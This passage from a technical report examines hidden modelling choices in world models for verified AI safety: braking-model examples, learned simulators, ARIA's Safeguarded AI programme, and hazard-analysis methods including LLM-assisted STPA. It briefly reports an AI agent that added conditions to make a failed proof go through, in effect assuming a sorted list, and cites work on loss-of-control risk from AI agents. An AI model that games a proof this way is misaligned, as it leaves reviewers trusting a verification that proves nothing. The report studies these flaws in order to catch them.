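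Another omission concerns what each player can see. In a version of noughts and crosses with partly hidden moves, Aguilar Martín withheld the rule for hiding moves. The resulting program predicted every change to the board correctly, but in only 2 per cent of cases did it correctly predict what a player could see. Tests of the transition relation cannot catch this error because they compare only boards, not what players can see.

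All these mistakes are at least in programs that people can read and rerun. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists exact reproducibility and the possibility of formal verification among the advantages of programs over neural networks that predict each transition. Some systems combine the two. In *Code World Model* (2026), a program tracks the state and a learned video model generates the images. A reader could check the program for a wet-road variable, but would have to watch the video to see whether the road looks wet.

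### Learned simulators

A neural simulator learns from recordings to predict the next image or sensor reading from earlier ones and the actions taken. Its designers never write down a list of state variables, but they fix a number of settings that limit what the model can represent. For a simulator trained on video from the vehicle's camera, they might look like this:

- **Frame rate.** At 10 frames per second and 20 m/s, the vehicle moves 2 m between images.
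- **Resolution.** If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a pixel spans about 7 cm at a distance of 40 m. A cable 2 cm thick may disappear.
- **Memory length.** A model that remembers five seconds of video has no record of hard braking a minute ago, so it cannot know that the brakes are hot.
- **Action set.** If the only actions are steering, accelerating and braking, nobody can ask the model what would happen if the vehicle sounded its horn.
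- **Training data.** A model trained only on dry roads may still produce a convincing video of the vehicle stopping on ice.

The first four are usually numbers or lists in the code, so engineers can look them up. It is much harder to find out which distinctions the network has learned to make with them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues mention Diamond, a neural simulator that sometimes shows the player walking through a wall or teleporting, even after training on almost 100 hours of data. Someone could search a program for its rule about walls, but a network spreads any such rule over many weights, and people mostly discover that it is missing by watching the simulated player walk through a wall.

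### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange world models on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. The scale doesn't measure readability, but one can ask at each level who would be able to read the choices:

| Level | World model | Who could read the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nobody directly |
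| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Engineers, but only the settings |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Testers, for the alternatives they think to try |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Those experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | People who can follow the link between the physics and the model |
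| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world | Anyone who can read the definition of "possible world" |

The Level 2 test checks whether the generator gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. If someone supplies a braking model with friction in it, the test can show that the generator always leaves friction out, but it can't detect a variable that the human-made models also leave out.

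Dalrymple and colleagues put programs written by language models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They put hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody has derived the braking model from the laws of physics, so by their definitions it fits Level 3 better.

Level 5 still requires these choices, although it appears to do without a world model. Some properties of the vehicle's software might hold in every possible world, such as "the software never orders the vehicle to brake and accelerate at once". "The vehicle never hits the wall" does not, because it is false in a world with ice. To prove even the first property, somebody has to define the possible worlds, perhaps as all sequences of 16-bit sensor readings arriving ten times a second. That definition fixes the variables, their precision and the time model. It also assumes that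 only sensor readings can influence the software, which would be false if an overheated chip caused errors.

### Measuring the error of a learned model

People can't read a learned model's choices directly, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how much those choices matter. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a world model while software verifies it. Each part of the model would come with a measure of its reliability. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, but the measurement it builds on already exists for small problems.

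In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a network to sort the situations an agent encounters into a finite number of groups, which become the states of a much smaller model. They also train a simplified policy that chooses actions based only on the current group. A model checker, software that works through a model's states, can then calculate how often this policy fails.

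To measure the error, they run the policy in the real environment. After each step, they compare the group that the next situation falls into with the model's prediction. Let P be the average difference between the real and predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R be the average error in the predicted reward. On average, the difference in long-run behaviour between a real situation and its group is then at most

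(R + γP) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later events count for less, so the choice of γ determines how much the distant future matters. With γ = 0.99, a failure 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a failure 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, improved the training method and reported results for standard test problems with γ = 0.99. These are three of them:

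| Task | Recorded quantities | States in the learned model | Upper bound on P | Discounted chance of failure in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 3.2% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 7.0% |

In the learned model, the car never fails to reach the top of the hill. But the measured error means the model's single-step predictions could be off by 0.38 on average, and the formula turns this into a bound of about 39 on a difference that can never exceed 1. The bound therefore gives no information about whether the real car fails. At this γ, P would have to be about 0.01 or less for the bound to be informative. The models are probably much better than the bound suggests, since the simplified policies performed about as well in the real environment as the originals. The measurements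 are also useful for comparing learned models with each other.

### What the measurement covers

A small measured error applies only to the policy that produced the data and the situations it visited. An earlier approach considered errors over the whole state space, but these are often infeasible to measure. Delgrange and colleagues therefore use average errors, which hardly constrain rare situations. Their limit on how differently two situations in the same group can behave includes the inverse of how often the agent visits each one. For a situation that makes up a millionth of the agent's experience, the limit is at least a million times as loose as the average.

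Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has never seen one there. Delgrange considers current error estimates too static for this case because they assume that the data distribution stays the same or that the agent has already explored everything. Delgrange proposes updating the estimates continuously and having the verifier mark such a route as uncertified. If a blocked corridor makes the old model useless, a language model would write a new one as a program, and a model checker would check it.

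This would help with the forklifts, since the robot can at least detect that it has little data about the shortcut. Like a runtime monitor, the method would miss a harm that the robot's sensors never record. It requires a label such as "unsafe" for each situation, and the learned model has to preserve these labels exactly. Suppose the robot labels a situation unsafe when its bumper touches something. If a forklift swerves to avoid the robot and knocks over a shelf, the label stays "safe" in both the data and the model, and the measured error is zero.

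The mathematics also assumes that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to the same range of situations. Any simulation that restarts after a crash satisfies this, but the assumption can fail in a real warehouse, because a restart doesn't undo an injury the robot has caused.

### People

Human behaviour is hard to capture in any kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They therefore prefer to give each person a set of possible behaviours, as with the pedestrian who may step into the road.

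The four kinds of choice then determine the size of the set. The vehicle needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m, and a child running at 5 m/s covers 20 m. If the model lets anyone start walking towards the road at any moment, the vehicle cannot safely pass a pavement right next to its lane at 20 m/s. At 5 m/s, it stops in one second, during which a walker covers 1.5 m.

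To let the vehicle drive faster, a modeller could assume that people who have seen it stay on the kerb. The model then needs a new state variable for whether each person has seen the vehicle. The vehicle's cameras can only estimate this from a proxy such as head direction. The model also needs a reaction time and a rule for someone who sees the vehicle but misjudges its speed.

People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million miles of safe driving may stop being good evidence if human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them. A causal diagram that omitted this change would lack an arrow from the vehicle's behaviour to the drivers'. A program that omitted it would predict a driver's next move from positions and speeds but not from earlier encounters with such vehicles. In a learned simulator,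 nobody could point to the omission. Recordings from before the vehicles became common would not show the change, so a model that omitted it could still have a tiny measured error on them.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to combine strong models of its own sensors with weaker models of social behaviour. But a guarantee that a vehicle won't hit anyone still depends on the weaker model of social behaviour.

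### What ARIA has built

The largest test of these ideas might have been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One of its three original areas, machine learning, was to use advanced AI to help experts build what ARIA called "best-in-class mathematical models of real-world complex dynamics". ARIA cancelled that area's £18 million main phase in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was improving faster than expected, which meant that many of the necessary capabilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team.

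Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, but the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end.

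World modelling continues mainly as work on languages and software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list has 22 theory projects, 15 of them active. They are meant to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants a common language that doesn't force modellers to make the state space finite or discrete, or to commit to one type of dynamics. A modeller could then keep d and v as real numbers and combine them with random or nondeterministic behaviour. Modellers would no longer have to make choices only because their tools demand them, but they would still have to think to include friction.

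Several tools exist or are in development. The Topos Institute demonstrated CatColab, its model-building software, at a programme meeting (*Safeguarded AI Meeting*, 2025). The research lab Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a platform on which the teams can combine their modelling tools and track versions (Ink & Switch, *Tenfold*). HASH has made Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. Its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the new thesis has stepped back from machine learning for world models, but that HASH continues to invest in it.

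HASH also leads the programme's most concrete modelling project. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes. Interviews are a sensible way to choose state variables, since the people who handle the medicines know what goes wrong with them. A Petri net, for example, represents a supply chain as places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. If a token stands for a pallet of vaccine, a pallet left in the sun for an afternoon looks the same in the model as one kept cold, unless someone tells the modeller to include temperature.

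## How can the choices be found and shown to a reviewer?

HASH could ask people what goes wrong with medicines before it built its models, but a reviewer usually gets a finished model and a correct proof, and has to work backwards to the choices. At least five methods can help, and it makes sense to combine them because each one misses something that another can find.

### Writing the choices down

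The simplest method is for modellers to keep a structured record. Ecologists published a format for this in 2006, called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). They designed it for agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as fish or households, that each follow their own rules. Early descriptions of these models were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild them. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, set out the current version, which has seven headings:

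1. Purpose and patterns
2. Entities, state variables and scales
3. Process overview and scheduling
4. Design concepts
5. Initialization
6. Input data
7. Submodels

Modellers list every variable and the model's resolution in space and time under "Entities, state variables and scales". They explain what happens, in what order, and when each variable changes under "Process overview and scheduling". For the braking model, these entries would be one vehicle, the variables d and v as exact numbers, a straight line and continuous time.

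Google Scholar listed 2,258 citations of the 2006 ODD paper by November 2019, but the share of agent-based modelling papers that use ODD has hardly changed since 2011, except in the life sciences. Many ODD records still lack the detail needed to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues think this is mainly because modellers describe the model in their heads instead of the program on their computer. They suggest the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". They now also encourage modellers to give reasons for each choice, which the original version of ODD did not cover. However, none of the seven headings is for things the modeller left out, so a modeller could fill in all seven for the braking model without mentioning slopes.

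A method for environmental forecasts looks for assumptions directly. Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, describe how to identify, review and prioritise them. In their earlier report, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (2005), analysts go through a calculation step by step and list what each step takes for granted, including whatever one assumption implies about others. Experts then pick out the most important assumptions and score each from 0 to 2 on six criteria:

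- whether the analyst would have chosen differently with more time, money or data
- how plausible the assumption is
- how many alternatives there were
- whether other analysts would have made the same choice
- whether stakeholders would have made it
- whether the analyst's own views or interests could have affected it

A separate score estimates how strongly the assumption influences the result. An assumption with low scores and a strong influence is a "weak link".

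Kloprogge and colleagues tested this method on two Dutch forecasts, one of the length of the growing season and the other of deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone. They listed 23 assumptions for the first and 24 for the second. The lists included a constant background level of ozone, ozone spread evenly within each grid cell, and a feedback between land use and the carbon cycle. These are choices about state variables, discretisation and causal channels, so the method can find the kinds of choice this report covers.

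The number of assumptions each workshop group listed depended on how it selected them. One group agreed on the seven most important. The other kept every assumption that at least one member had picked, and ended up with 14. Everyone who filled in the evaluation form felt that the groups had found the main assumptions, but this is weak evidence because three people had dropped out of the ozone group at the last minute, which left parts of the calculation without a specialist who might have noticed more.

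### Changing one choice at a time

Modellers can also verify the same property in two models that differ in a single choice. If the verdict changes, the verdict depends on that choice. Dantas and colleagues used this method to trace 54 false alarms to unrestricted inputs, and Kordy and colleagues used it to find that 3 of their 30 verdicts depended on assuming perfect clocks.

The method is most useful when a choice is easy to change. Dantas and colleagues keep the hardware assumptions separate from the program, in a short description of the circuit board that gives the word width, the resolution of the inputs and outputs, and the wiring. An engineer can swap in another board's description and run the check again.

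*AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to proofs and uses it to improve algorithms that make language models faster or smaller. An AI agent writes a published algorithm as a graph of assumptions, definitions and theorems, and Lean checks the proof. The system then changes one assumption and re-proves only the statements that depend on it.

In one of these algorithms, a small model drafts a fixed number of tokens (short pieces of text) and a large model checks them. The graph shows that only the claim about efficiency depends on the number being fixed, so a designer can let it vary and the proof that the output matches the large model's will still hold.

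AutoAssumption started from 26 published algorithms and found a higher-scoring variant of every one, although the smallest gains were within the noise. One variant, which removes half of a model's weights, compares their importance across a whole matrix instead of within each row. It damaged the model less than any published method that Sadalski and colleagues tested. A system that edits code freely did about as well overall, scoring 79.7 against 79.3 on a test of long texts. But a single edit can alter several choices, which makes it harder to tell which one helped.

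The same problem affects comparisons between existing models. The 2005 and 2020 models of the Wi-Fi handshake differ in at least five choices, so a difference in their verdicts would not show which choices caused it.

Changing only one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. Suppose the vehicle starts braking 52 m from the wall. It needs 51 m to stop on a wet road that limits braking to 3.9 m/s², and 46 m on a dry road with a delay of 0.3 s, so it stops in time in both cases. With both the wet road and the delay, it needs 57 m and hits the wall. Eight choices with one alternative each give 8 single changes, 28 pairs and 256 combinations in all. Software can often check that many, but somebody still has to think of the eight alternatives.

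### Starting from the harm

Hazard analysis can suggest alternatives to try. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, developed a widely used method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. STPA therefore starts from the harm and not from the model. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, list five steps:

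1. Name the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which includes every controller, its commands and the feedback it receives.
3. Look for ways in which each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each of these.
5. Turn the results into safety requirements.

The third step uses a fixed list of four ways in which a command can go wrong. For "apply the brakes", it might produce this:

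| Type of unsafe command | Example | What the braking model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The wheels lock, so the software calculates a speed of zero | The difference between true and measured speed |
| Given when it causes harm | Another car is close behind | Other vehicles |
| Too early or too late | The controller waits for its next reading | Delay |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes stay on all the way down a mountain pass | Brake temperature |

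Thinking about the vehicle was enough to find all four gaps, without reading the Lean code. The method is less suited to finding choices about numbers. For example, none of the five steps would prompt an analyst to ask whether the controller uses 16 bits or 32.

The results of STPA also depend on who does the analysis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied it to a company that uses AI agents to write its own code. They point out that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. In their view, such methods let reviewers audit these judgements but do not remove them.

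Because the work is slow, researchers have tried using language models for parts of it. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had analysts discuss three versions of a simple system with ChatGPT, and 64 per cent of its responses contained something useful. Qi and colleagues used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and compared its results with human experts' analysis. Given one short instruction, it missed some of the unsafe commands the experts had found but identified some they had not. It found everything on the experts' list and more when experts reviewed each answer and asked follow-up questions.

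The wording of the questions also mattered. In a second system, which manages electricity demand, questions tailored to STPA raised the share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points compared with general prompting advice, but produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command. The tailored questions are probably worse for finding missing influences, because an expert can discard wrong suggestions but cannot use correct ones that were never made.

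Other trials found serious weaknesses in models working alone:

- *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides, describes a trial on a communications satellite. ChatGPT had the STPA handbook but listed faults in components, such as a broken thermal control system, and none of them met the handbook's definition of a hazard.
- Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses of both ChatGPT and Gemini.
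- *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested a related method of hazard analysis. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were semantically valid.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy on models that engineers had built for real systems. Most of these trials used language models that are now well out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

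A more lasting limit comes from the method. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. With models from five vendors, this produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. But the language model draws the control structure without any slots to fill. If the structure doesn't show that the driver also has a brake pedal, the tool won't create a slot for anything the driver might do wrong.

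### Comparing independent models

Two teams can model the same system independently. Wherever their models differ, at least one team made a choice that the system's description did not require.

Suppose one team records d and v, and another records d, v and the friction μ. To compare the models, the teams drop μ from each of the second model's states and check whether the next states match. They don't, because two states with the same d and v but different μ lead to different speeds. The mismatch shows that the first model assumes a particular road surface.

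*Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes three AI agents that each wrote a formal model of selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list and moves it to the front of the unsorted part. One agent assumed that the search for the smallest item succeeds, without modelling how. Another left out a condition that one of the proofs needed. The third added conditions to make a failed proof go through, and these in effect required the list to be sorted already.

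Someone who saw only the third agent's successful proof could easily miss that. Comparing the three models would reveal it, because the other two can start from an unsorted list while the third gets stuck. Wang and colleagues chose the example to motivate their method, so it does not show how often comparisons find such errors.

AutoAssumption does something similar on a larger scale, pooling the assumptions from 89 algorithms so that a researcher can see which algorithms share an assumption and which do without it. Some of these assumptions were implicit in the original papers, such as whether one memory budget covers all of a model's layers.

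But Sadalski and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are not canonical. A language model splits each algorithm into assumptions, and a second formalisation could state a different set that still proves the same result. Checking the proofs in Lean cannot show which set to prefer, because both proofs would be valid. Some assumptions, such as those about how the graphics processor is structured, can stay implicit. The team has not measured how much the pool would change if they repeated the work.

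Models can be hard to compare because teams use different names for the same thing. Tetteh and colleagues first compared hazard analyses by their labels, and their tool reported total disagreement between models that had merely used synonyms. Matching shared words worked better but still missed many paraphrases. For formal models, proving that the states correspond is more reliable than matching names but takes more work.

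The method cannot reveal a choice that every team makes. Engineers trained on the same textbooks may all treat the road as level, and AI agents built on the same language model are likely to make many of the same choices. Teams with different backgrounds are therefore more useful than additional teams of the same kind.

### Languages that make structure visible

A causal diagram turns omissions into claims that people can check one by one. Take six variables: distance, speed, brake pedal, deceleration, road surface and brake temperature. Each could directly influence the other five, so there are 30 possible arrows. Suppose the diagram has these seven:

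- from distance and from speed to the pedal, because the controller uses both
- from the pedal, the road surface and the temperature to deceleration
- from deceleration to speed
- from speed to distance

Each of the 23 missing arrows is a claim that one variable does not directly influence another. Most of these claims are obviously true. For example, the distance to the wall doesn't change the road surface. But the claim that the pedal doesn't directly influence brake temperature is false. A reviewer could check all 23 in less than an hour. A diagram with 60 variables would have 3,540 possible arrows, so larger diagrams need software or some way to divide the work.

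The Topos Institute's CatColab supports several kinds of diagram, including one in which users mark each arrow as positive or negative and the software can search for feedback loops. It could find such a loop in the way cautious vehicles and other drivers affect each other. The more cautiously the vehicle drives, the more boldly other drivers cut in front of it, and the more cautiously it then has to drive. Seeing the loop could help a reviewer notice that the effect may grow, even if each arrow looks harmless by itself.

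Text can also show a model's structure. Meng and colleagues describe software through individuals, values, actions and facts. A rule for each type of action lists the facts it requires and the facts it adds or removes. If the rule for "brake" lists only speed and distance, braking changes nothing else in the model, and a reader can ask whether that is true of the car.

The case for these languages rests mostly on arguments and examples like these. A better test would give reviewers the same flawed model with and without a diagram and count how many omissions they found. Diagrams also have gaps, since an arrow does not normally show how long an influence takes or how precisely the model stores a number, and a diagram that leaves out temperature gives no information about it.

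### A record for the braking model

A one-page record can collect the results. In the table below, the vehicle always starts 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and only one choice changes at a time. "Short" is how much more room the vehicle would have needed.

| Choice | What it assumes | Variation tried | Verdict | Check in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b is always 5 m/s² | Dry road and good tyres all the way | b = 3 m/s² | Fails, 26.7 m short | Test the brakes early and measure the deceleration |
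| No slope | Level road | 10 per cent downhill | Fails, about 10 m short | Tilt sensor or map |
| No air resistance | Air never pushes the vehicle forwards | Drag in still air | Holds | Wind reports |
| Measured speed equals v | Tyres of the expected size | Tyres 5 per cent larger | Fails, 3.7 m short | Compare with radar |
| Exact distances | No rounding | Nearest metre | Fails, up to 0.5 m short | Compare readings with surveyed distances |
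| Unlimited numbers | v² always fits in memory | 16-bit numbers, in centimetres | Fails, almost 40 m short | Verify the program at the real word width |
| Instant reaction | Continuous readings and no delay | One reading every 0.1 s | Fails, up to 2 m short | Log the longest delay |
| Braking does not affect b | Brakes stay cool | 2 per cent weaker after each stop | Holds once, then 0.8 m short | Plot the deceleration of every stop |
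| Only the wall matters | The vehicle harms nobody else | A car close behind | Holds, but the cars may collide | Rear sensor, and a wider requirement |

Because 40 m leaves no margin, every unfavourable change to the vehicle's motion makes the proof fail, so the size of each shortfall is more informative than the verdict. Braking 8 m earlier would cover the rounding, the reading interval, the larger tyres and one warm stop, even if all four occurred together. It would not cover the slope or the wet road, and no reasonable margin would cover the overflow.

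The two rows in which the proof holds need as much care as the others. Air resistance helps the vehicle stop in still air, but a tailwind of more than 20 m/s would push it towards the wall, so the verdict applies only to the variation in that row and not to air resistance in general. The last row is worse, because the proof holds even if the cars collide.

The last column may be the most useful to a reviewer because it shows which choices somebody will check while the vehicle is in use. An empty cell would show that nobody has planned a check. The entries also need dates and names, since a check of the tyres stops being valid when somebody fits new ones.

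### A record for a learned world model

For a neural simulator, engineers could still fill in most of the first column from its settings, but the second column would be much harder. They could write that the training videos contain only dry roads, but not what the network has learned about friction. The ODD motto doesn't help here, because nobody can describe what a network does the way they can describe a program's rules.

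Testing variations would take more work and be less conclusive. To find out whether the choice of training data matters, engineers would have to train a second network on data that includes icy roads. The two networks would also differ because training involves chance, so engineers would need to train each version several times before they could attribute a difference to the data.

The verdict would usually be a failure rate, not a proof. Sadalski and colleagues similarly argue that they can measure the quality of a language model's answers with a benchmark but cannot build a proof around it, because that quality depends on statistics of the data that nobody fully understands. Small differences in failure rate take many test runs to detect. Engineers need roughly 2,300 independent runs of each version to distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent reliably.

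Hazard analysis would change least, because it starts from the vehicle and the harm. The table of unsafe braking commands would be the same for any world model, and each row suggests a test. Engineers could use the simulator to predict what happens when the vehicle brakes with a car close behind or after a long descent. This could reveal omissions, such as a memory too short to include the descent or a lack of rear-facing cameras, even if the engineers don't understand the network.

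Comparing independent models would help too. If two simulators disagree about an icy bend, at least one of them is wrong, though they could also agree because they learned the same mistake from the same videos.

### Does a record give false comfort?

A page with every cell filled in looks finished, so reviewers may spend their time checking its nine rows and none looking for a tenth. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops a theory of this effect for safety analyses drafted by AI, in which the draft narrows what people consider. The theory has four parts: the draft sets the categories, checking it takes time away from searching for other hazards, people doubt a hazard that it leaves out, and managers shorten the schedule because it arrived quickly.

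In the theory, these effects multiply. If each one left an engineer with 80 per cent of the ability to find further hazards, all four together would leave 41 per cent. Siddique assumes, but has not measured, that engineers spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort checking the draft. In the closest experiment Siddique cites, which involved 758 consultants, those with AI assistance did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment was not about safety analysis, so the size of the effect in safety analysis is still unknown.

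The theory suggests that reviewers should list the missing influences themselves before they see the record or ask an AI system for suggestions, and then merge the lists. This takes little effort and keeps the first draft from setting everyone's categories.

The overlap between independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many choices are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 choices, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together the reviewers have found 10, so about 2 remain.

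This calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every choice is equally easy to find. Reviewers tend to notice the same obvious choices, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A choice that nobody in the field has thought of will not appear on either list. The estimate can therefore indicate that a record is incomplete, but it cannot show that a record is complete. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure that could lead to harm.

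To avoid implying that it is complete, a record could list who looked for omissions, what methods they used, how much time they spent, and which possible influences nobody has examined yet. It could also list the events after which it should be reopened, such as an unexplained alarm, a new kind of road or a change of tyres.
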